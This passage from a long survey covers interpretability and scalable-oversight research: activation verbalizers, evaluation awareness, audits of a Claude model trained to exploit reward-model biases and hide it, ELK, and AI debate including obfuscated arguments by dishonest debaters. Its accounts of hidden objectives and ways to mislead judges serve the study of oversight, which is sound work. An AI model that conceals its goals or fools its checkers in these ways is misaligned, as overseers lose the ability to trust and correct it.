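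These results show that the measure moves in the right direction, but they don't show that its size is meaningful. For each transcript, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random places in the response and counted the transcript as suspicious if at least one mentioned a test. If the descriptions wrongly mentioned a test 1% of the time, and the errors were independent, about 39% of transcripts would count as suspicious from errors alone. With an error rate of 0.1%, about 5% would. Sampling 100 places instead of 50 would raise the figure even if the model didn't change. The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail test, the model voiced its suspicion in more transcripts than the descriptions detected, probably because 50 places cover only a small part of a long response. A score of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test, or that it suspects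 one 20% of the time.

It is also unclear what the measure tracks. Tests look different from ordinary conversations, and the realistic rewrites reduced that difference. A verbalizer could therefore produce the same results by recovering the text from the activations and judging for itself whether it looked like a test. Steering is better evidence because it changes the activations directly. But the researchers made the steering vector by comparing a prompt that announces a test with one that doesn't, so the verbalizer might only have recognised the announcement. Šekrst and Geld conclude from the three manipulations that some internal state tracks the difference between testing and real use, but a state that means "this is written like an exam question" would also track that difference.

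Separate evidence suggests that such states affect what models say. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes to find a direction that separated tests from ordinary use. Steering open models towards the "test" side made them talk more about being in a test. The largest effect was about 3.5 times as big in Olmo3-7B Think as in the larger Olmo3-32B Think. Strong steering can also break a model. At some settings, Qwen3-32B returned empty responses, which make the results harder to interpret.

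### Audits with a planted answer

Researchers can also test a mapping on a model that they have trained to have a known concept. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which are systems that score another model's answers during training. The biases included rewarding chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

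Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate the altered model, which it could question and inspect using various tools for reading activations. It succeeded if it discovered that the odd behaviours all exploited known biases in reward models. With natural language autoencoders, but without the altered model's training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Without the autoencoders, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations.

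This is a clear improvement, though the auditor still failed in more than five out of six attempts. The autoencoders mainly helped the auditor connect the behaviours it found to their common cause, and didn't help it find significantly more individual behaviours. The layer also mattered, since an autoencoder for a later layer yielded references to particular biases but none to reward models.

The researchers had trained the autoencoder on generic text that didn't include the Oxford documents. But both halves began as copies of the altered model, so they already contained what it had learned about the study. A correct description could therefore have come partly from the verbalizer's own knowledge, as when activation oracles revealed facts that censored Chinese models withheld. The source of the description matters to someone testing whether the verbalizer reads activations correctly, though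 not to an auditor who only wants the secret.

Researchers also need to check the answers they plant in a model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added a vector for a chosen concept to a Qwen model's activations and counted how often the resulting descriptions named that concept. They made each vector from 64 pairs of passages. They dropped "xylophones" because its vector didn't make the model talk about xylophones, so they had no reason to think the vector represented that concept.

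Models with planted secrets may also be unusually easy to read. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and put the difference into words, which revealed the secret for most of the models. This method requires a version of the model without the secret, and nobody has a version of a new model that lacks only its unwanted goals.

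### Predicting answers to altered questions

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on behaviour that nobody had planted. They searched ordinary conversations for surprising behaviour, then edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function in a computer program in 26 of 30 responses, stating that it returned numbers from 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

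Claude Opus 4.8 then read each conversation and estimated the chance that a proposed edit would change the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. In some runs, it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into labelled features. None of these tools improved its predictions. Across 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, the tools changed Claude's AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings, and every change was small enough to be due to chance.

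The tools' output usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included the causal link only 0.6% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same kinds of tool do better in audits. A planted secret shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for anything out of place. But the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, and the auditor has to work out which of many familiar things made the difference.

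A correct prediction is also weak evidence for an explanation if people would have made it anyway. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations kept suggesting that the user was really a Russian speaker, long before the model wrote any Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that the training data contained questions translated into English whose answers were still in the original language, and later found such data. This held-out prediction is weak evidence for the descriptions because two older Claude models could guess the cause without seeing any activations. When Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to them and asked for possible causes, the correct one was among the first three suggestions in 10 of 10 attempts by Opus 4.1 and 6 of 10 by Opus 4.5.

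Models' own explanations of their answers have done somewhat better. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then changed one or two details. Five other models predicted the new answer, with and without the first model's explanation of its original answer. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

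gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, for instance, the gain would be 0.09/0.30 = 30%. Across the 18 models, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the new answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 made the car swerve.

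The two projects differ on whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, including stronger models. They take this as a sign of self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. At least in that experiment, accurate predictions were not evidence that the predictor had read anything from inside the model.

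### People's confidence and the choice of test questions

Most of these experiments used AI models to make the predictions, but in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. After the participants read GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. They did well when an explanation gave a rule they could apply to the new question, but sometimes a convincing but irrelevant detail led them to abandon a correct guess. People could similarly approve a mapping because its explanations make them feel able to predict the AI, even if their predictions are hardly more accurate.

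The results also depended on how Hong and Roth altered the questions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6 percentage points when the new question added background information, but lowered it by 2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found a much larger difference when they trained models to write reasoning from which another model could predict their answers. When test questions contained a planted hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, training improved detection of the hint's influence by 35 points. On questions altered in more varied ways, it improved predictions by only 2 points. The training also did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer rather than for one. Someone who tested the trained models only with hints in favour of an answer would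 greatly overestimate how reliable their reasoning is.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

In chess, people have learned machine concepts that they hadn't found themselves, and have shown this by applying them to new positions. Human concepts may describe the strongest parts of a chess program poorly. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers that drive its best play.

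Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts by comparing lines of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected. Each candidate concept was a direction in the activations that separated the two. The researchers kept a candidate only if an earlier version of AlphaZero that lacked the concept could learn it from examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because activations from human games could describe them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

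Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved a set of puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
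| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work.

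The grandmaster study had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions might have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. When teaching neural networks, they controlled for this by training some on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the networks that studied a particular concept learned more. A similar comparison with grandmasters would show how much of their improvement came from the concepts themselves.

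The researchers struggled to describe what the puzzles for a single concept had in common, so the grandmasters may have learned to use concepts that nobody has translated, which is encouraging for people who want to learn from an AI. But the correct answer to each puzzle was whatever AlphaZero played, so a higher score means only that a grandmaster had become better at predicting AlphaZero.

### What people can observe

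People can score a held-out prediction only if they can observe the outcome, so a human simulator, which answers as a person would, can do well on this test. If people open the vault after each trial, they will catch a simulator that relies on the video alone, but training on the results may only teach it to simulate better-informed people.

Editing the predictor's internal state may not solve this, because people still judge an edit by its visible effects. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and put a perfect picture of it in front of the camera. Erasing the theft from the predictor's internal state but leaving the picture may not change the predicted video at all, while erasing the picture changes it immediately. A test that rewards visible effects would therefore favour "the camera shows a diamond" over "the diamond is in the vault". A forecast of what a jeweller will find could distinguish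 the two, unless the jeweller would be fooled too.

### Whether a guarantee would prove too much

Some researchers hope for a method that is guaranteed to extend a concept correctly from cases people can label to cases they can't. In response to the original ELK report, contributors to an AI safety forum argued that such a guarantee would prove too much. Let *E* be a set of easy cases that people can label perfectly. The method must produce a reporter that meets two conditions:

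- Safety: it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no".
- Generalisation: it answers "yes" in at least one case outside *E*.

Because every "yes" is certain to be right, people can add the new case to *E* and run the method again. If they can always train a predictor that computes the information needed for the next step, they can continue until no cases are left. They would start with a finite set of labels for ordinary situations and end up with a reporter that is right about everything.

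The contributors find this hard to believe, because extending a concept to strange situations depends on what people value. Suppose surgery turned a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would seem healthy but starve, because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original to its owner. A reporter would have to know that the change matters for "Is the dog healthy?" but not for "Is the diamond in the vault?". The training labels contain only plain facts about ordinary cases, so it is unclear where this knowledge would come from.

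One objection is that the reporter could answer "ambiguous" about strange arrangements of atoms, since the vault's owner only needs a plan that keeps the diamond safe in the ordinary sense. The process might also stop at a limited set of cases, such as the logical consequences of the original labels. The contributors reply that knowing where to stop also requires knowledge of human values. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would see no reason to call the dog's case ambiguous. The contributors concede that they haven't shown that the process would reach every case, and that they have no formal proof of impossibility.

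Another objection is that the argument starts from questions with clear answers, but its strange conclusion is about cases where the question's meaning is unclear. If the set includes those cases from the start, there is little reason to believe that people could always find a suitable predictor. If it leaves them out, the conclusion is only that the reporter would be right about every case with a clear answer, which is much less strange. This objection removes most of the apparent paradox, but people still have to decide which cases have clear answers.

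The argument also depends on certainty, which held-out tests can't provide. Suppose each round had a 99% chance of adding only correct answers. After 100 rounds, there would be about a 37% chance that every added answer was correct. People who extend a concept step by step therefore need new evidence as they go, and they have to know what to look for. In the dog's case, someone would have to think to ask whether it can still eat.

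## Cross-examination and debate

Cross-examination lets the checker choose each question after hearing the last answer. A list of questions people wrote before the dog's surgery probably wouldn't mention food, but someone questioning the reporter might reach that subject in a few steps, by asking what the surgeons had changed and then what else in the dog's life depended on the shape of its molecules. Cross-examination also makes preparation harder for a dishonest reporter, which can't predict the later questions.

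### What a weak checker can learn from a strong prover

The theory of interactive proofs describes conversations of this kind. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier, who has little computing power but can ask questions and make random choices.

Suppose the prover claims that two wines taste different, and the verifier can't taste any difference. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose a wine, pours it, and asks which one it is. A prover who can't tell the wines apart has to guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Twenty correct answers can therefore make the verifier almost certain of a difference they can't perceive. But the answers don't show whether "sweeter" is the right word for that difference, which a translation also has to get right.

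A single prover can convince the verifier of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A single prover can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer with that much memory could try every way the conversation might go and find the most convincing replies. It could then work out whether the verifier would be convinced, and so answer the question without a prover.

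With two provers who can't communicate, a verifier can check a much wider range of claims, a class called NEXP, which includes claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long. Neither prover knows what the verifier has asked the other, so both must in effect settle their answers to every possible question in advance. It is as if each prover held a copy of the same enormous document, and the verifier read a few lines from each and checked that they matched. To defend a false claim, the provers need answers that pass the verifier's checks whichever questions it asks. As far as anyone knows, finding the best such answers can take more than exponential time.

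Christiano and colleagues compare a reporter answering about one video to a prover in a separate room. They use this comparison to explain why consistency checks across many videos might favour honesty. Honesty is the best policy for a much broader class of questions with two separated provers than with one.

In the mathematical result, the verifier's questions are designed so that no set of answers supporting a false claim is likely to pass, but people questioning a reporter have no such guarantee. Two copies of a human simulator would give matching answers without any coordination, because both would use the same model of human belief. Questioning them separately would expose a reporter that makes up its answers as it goes, but not one that draws them all from a consistent model.

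### Two AIs arguing over a mapping

A person may not know which follow-up questions to ask. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving that job to a second AI. Two AIs take turns making short statements about a disputed question, and a human then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each AI has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

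In a dispute over a translation, one AI would defend the proposed mapping and another would attack it. Suppose the defender's mapping for the Game of Life counts any five adjacent live cells as a D. The attacker argues that the R-pentomino has five adjacent live cells but doesn't behave like a D. To save the mapping, the defender must deny one of those two claims. The judge can check both by drawing the pattern and applying the rules once. The pattern then has six live cells, while a D always has five. The judge can do this even if they would never have thought of the R-pentomino themselves.

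*AI safety via debate* concludes that, with the best possible play on both sides, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, compared with only NP when judging answers directly. To see where the extra power comes from, suppose a claim rests on ten sub-claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level has a million claims, but the judge rules on only one of them because the debate follows a single path. If the original claim is false and the reasoning connecting the levels is valid, at least one of its sub-claims must be false. A skilled attacker can therefore choose a false sub-claim at each level until they reach one that the judge can see is false.

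A single prover can also reach PSPACE, but the method rewrites the verifier's calculation as algebra, which requires knowing exactly how that calculation works. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that applying it to a human judge would require something like reading the code behind human judgement. Debate with a second AI avoids this requirement because it needs only the judge's verdicts.

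### Pinning down what a debater meant

In 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of AIs. Two people who understood a tricky physics question argued for different answers, and a judge who found the question confusing had at most ten minutes to read the debate and pick the right answer. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues set a target of more than 90% correct verdicts, because they wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage.

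Their early debates had few rules and didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with other questions. The team then made the debates recursive. Each side made a few short claims, the other side raised objections, and the next round dealt with only one of the disputed claims. This made evasion harder, but a 250-character argument leaves a lot undefined, which gave the dishonest debater a new advantage.

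In one debate, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice together with the air, an increase would make the water spill over, but displacement doesn't increase. When challenged, the debater could use the first meaning to defend the claim that displacement increases, and the second to defend the claim that the increase makes the water spill over. The honest debater could explain the trick, but judges found the explanation hard to follow.

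Barnes and colleagues dealt with this by allowing a debater to cross-examine a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy has no information about which step has since come under attack. If it defines "the iceberg" as only the ice, the honest debater attacks the second step, and if it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the first. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. If the copy gives no definite answer, the judge can see that too.

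The same method could stop someone defending a mapping from switching between two meanings of a term. The defender might use "the diamond" to mean the original stone when explaining why the mapping matters to the vault's owner, but to mean anything that looks like that stone when explaining why the mapping fits the data. A copy of the defender, questioned before the attack, would have to choose one meaning, and the attacker could then challenge the step that fails under that meaning.

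The team couldn't copy human debaters, so it devised substitutes. Under one rule, a debater who gave an unexpected answer had to say what they had meant earlier, and the debate started again from that point. A developer can copy an AI much more easily, by running the same model on the conversation as it stood earlier. Because the copies can't communicate, they act like provers who are kept apart, and in theory cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP.

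The copies may also make training unstable. Suppose two teams of two play rock-paper-scissors, all four players are copies of one another, and teammates lose if they choose different moves. Each player needs to be predictable to a teammate but unpredictable to opponents who think the same way. Barnes and colleagues believe that debate with cross-examination has the same problem and that it has no stable pair of strategies.

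Judges were also told to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so a judge who caught someone lying knew whom to reject. This assumption works as a training rule if it makes honesty the best strategy, but it would be dangerous in a single dispute over a mapping, because the AI that exposes a wrong translation may be defending another wrong one.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes ran into a different problem when playing both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt further from one pipe than from another. The dishonest side relied on Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. The honest side was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because its conclusion would make a perpetual motion machine possible if there were no friction, but couldn't say where the mistake was.

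Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* called this the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that an argument contains a flaw but neither can find it. Its simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Quick tests can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by picking some number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which. The honest debater can insist that there must be a flaw somewhere, but the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof.

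Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, because a judge might learn to distrust arguments about factors. They were more worried that they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied. To construct one, a debater starts with an answer that may be false and picks a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way, using a further sub-claim. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed enough falsehoods to make the original answer easy to defend.

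Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Two of the arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up had about 20 to 30 steps before they were half finished, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater. If 30 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 74%. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a reason to expect long arguments. An AI may have a short way of working out an answer, but the version a person could judge may have too many steps for the AI to write out.

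Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could show an enormous argument to be trustworthy by exploring only small parts of it. They concluded that people can trust an argument only when random checks would probably find a flaw if it were wrong. The argument must therefore be fairly short, or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

### Betting on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea of robustness to design a debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then says whether a probability is too high or too low and picks a sub-claim for the next round. A human judges the claim they reach at the end.

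Suppose the prover divides the search for a number's smallest factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that the factor isn't in it. Both AIs know that one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, while also saying that they can't all be true. If the prover says that 90% is too low for a certain range, it gains 0.1 points if that claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The prover can't gain on average from a flaw that it can't locate, whereas in an ordinary debate the critic would have had to name the right range.

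An honest prover can gain reward because it knows the answers to its own sub-claims and can tell when the estimator is wrong. Rewards grow each round, so the reward it gains when a human finally judges a claim outweighs any it lost to earlier false estimates.

These guarantees require the honest prover to be able to answer every sub-claim it introduces, and the human judgements at the end to be correct. The protection against a dishonest prover holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The estimator may also need a lot of computation. The bound on its work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each step. This factor is about 33,000 with five sub-claims and about a billion with ten.

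The most restrictive assumption is that the argument must be stable. If no sub-claim has more than a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ. The original version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the researchers found and corrected. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with a claim that is true if most studies support it, and Li and colleagues use a similar example with 99 papers:

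| Argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | About 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 50 |
| All 99 papers must support it | 99 |

A quarter of the supporting papers would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion in the first row, but one wrong paper would be enough to overturn the conclusion in either of the other two rows.

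In October 2026, Li and colleagues turned this observation into a simpler debate. The first AI breaks its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The second either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive, or picks a sub-claim at random, weighted toward the ones that matter more. If the original claim is false, the second AI has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim at each level, even if it doesn't know which ones are false. Over *d* levels, its chance of exposing the false claim is at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*.

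With five levels and a ρ of 4, each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim. About 3,100 repetitions would catch one 95% of the time, while a complete check with 99 sub-claims at each step would require about 9.5 billion judgements. With a ρ of 50, the chance per attempt might be only 1 in 312 million. This debate protects against a false answer to each question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts can do much better.

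How well debate can check a mapping depends heavily on the kind of claim being made. "This mapping gives the right answer in most scenes" can be a stable claim, since a few bad examples don't make it false. "The diamond will be safe under this plan" may depend on a chain of events, where faking one event would make the claim false, and a search for good-looking plans could find the event that is easiest to fake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their debate will reject some true arguments of this kind because it can't distinguish them from false ones. They also think people should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many vague human judgements.

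### Experiments with weaker judges

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model or person argues for an answer and replies to the judge's questions. Both human and AI judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were human, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The paper observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is usually in a consultancy. People who question a single translator about its mapping are in this weaker position too.

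Later experiments have given debate more qualified support. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed disputed factual claims, including some about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges given the backgrounds and beliefs of particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time with debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

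*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed beforehand, so that knowledge they already had wouldn't look like an effect of the debate:

| Judge | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

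The change under consultancy could be due to chance, as could the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 (*p* = 0.068). In most other settings, AI judges did not improve nearly as much as people did. These two AI judges also had less room to improve, since they were right about 85% of the time before the debate. People improved a lot, but their final accuracy was far below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues had wanted.

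*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested whether debate helps a weaker model score a stronger model's answers. Debate worked better than consultancy for three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. A single critique provided most of the benefit, so hearing one good objection may matter more than a long exchange. The paper also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability. But success in every game fell as the stronger system improved, which is a bad sign for checking translations from a predictor far more capable than its judges.

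Debate may also be the wrong format for the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreements together instead of trying to win. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the models, this raised the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger groups. The researchers think weak judges find it easier to check an agreement reached step by step than to decide between two sophisticated arguments. Collaboration creates a risk for mappings, however, because if both models agree on a human simulator's answers, the judge would have nothing to examine.

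### Questioning a model that reads activations

Cross-examination also requires a translator that accepts questions. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built don't, because the verbalizer receives the same instructions every time. People can sample several descriptions of one activation and see what recurs, but they can't ask the verbalizer to explain a surprising phrase.

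Activation oracles accept questions, but as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, researchers can train such models only on cases where there is another way to learn what the activations contain, such as reading the prompt. Answers about anything else depend on how well the training generalises. A good cross-examiner tends to ask unusual questions, which are the ones the training supports least.

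An oracle's answers can also change when someone rewords the question. If two answers conflict, the oracle may have misread the activation, or it may have reacted to a word in one of the questions. Asking each question in several wordings helps to tell which happened, but it also gives a questioner more chances to get the answer they want. Barnes and colleagues let a debater ask a copy the same question about ten times and choose which reply to show the judge. If an oracle is sensitive to wording, the judge should see all the replies.

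The question can also suggest a false answer. Verbalizers often invent details that fit the theme of a text, and a question can provide a theme. "Where did the thief hide the diamond?" assumes there was a thief, so the oracle might name a plausible hiding place even if the activation contains no trace of a theft. One precaution is to ask the same question about scenes known to involve no theft. If the oracle names a hiding place there too, its answer about the disputed scene is weak evidence. Questioning separate copies wouldn't replace this precaution, since the wording could lead each copy to invent a similar story.

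### Whether debate could find the right mapping

Christiano and colleagues believe that debate would not solve ELK even if researchers overcame every other objection to it. Debate can teach people a great deal about the vault by breaking claims into parts that they can judge. But if the predictor's model has no variable for diamonds, an argument about whether the diamond is in the room becomes an argument about which states of the predictor count as "the diamond is in the room". A defender of the human simulator could point out that its mapping agrees with every case people have labelled, and the judge would have no other labelled case to test it against.

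Barnes and Christiano found a similar limit through a different argument. They distinguish between knowledge gained by reasoning step by step and knowledge gained by seeing many examples. Debate suits the first kind. An expert may have good reason to trust an intuition that has worked thousands of times but be unable to turn it into an argument a layperson could check. A predictor trained on vast amounts of video could have many such intuitions about what is happening in the vault. Barnes and Christiano thought people would need some other way to trust what a model has learned from data.

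In one of Christiano and colleagues' plans for using a solution to ELK, two AIs debate which of two people someone should trust to make decisions on their behalf. The AIs support their predictions about what would happen by asking the predictor questions through a reporter that already works. Because the debate would rely on the reporter's translations, it couldn't establish that they were correct.

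Even so, if someone gave them a powerful AI tomorrow, they would use debate to improve people's understanding as much as possible, and combine it with scenes designed to be hard for a dishonest reporter. They think this might have a good chance of catching many bad reporters. They also describe a hope, common among researchers who are optimistic about alignment, that people can manage with weaker AIs whose work debate can break into understandable parts. Those AIs could then help find a better method before anyone has to trust a system whose concepts people cannot understand.

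Other supporters see a smaller role for debate because they expect ordinary training to achieve more. Language models already apply much of what they learn from questions with checkable answers to questions that are harder to check, and these supporters expect this to continue. Debate would then only have to make this generalisation more reliable, and its value would depend on how much reliability it adds for the cost of training.
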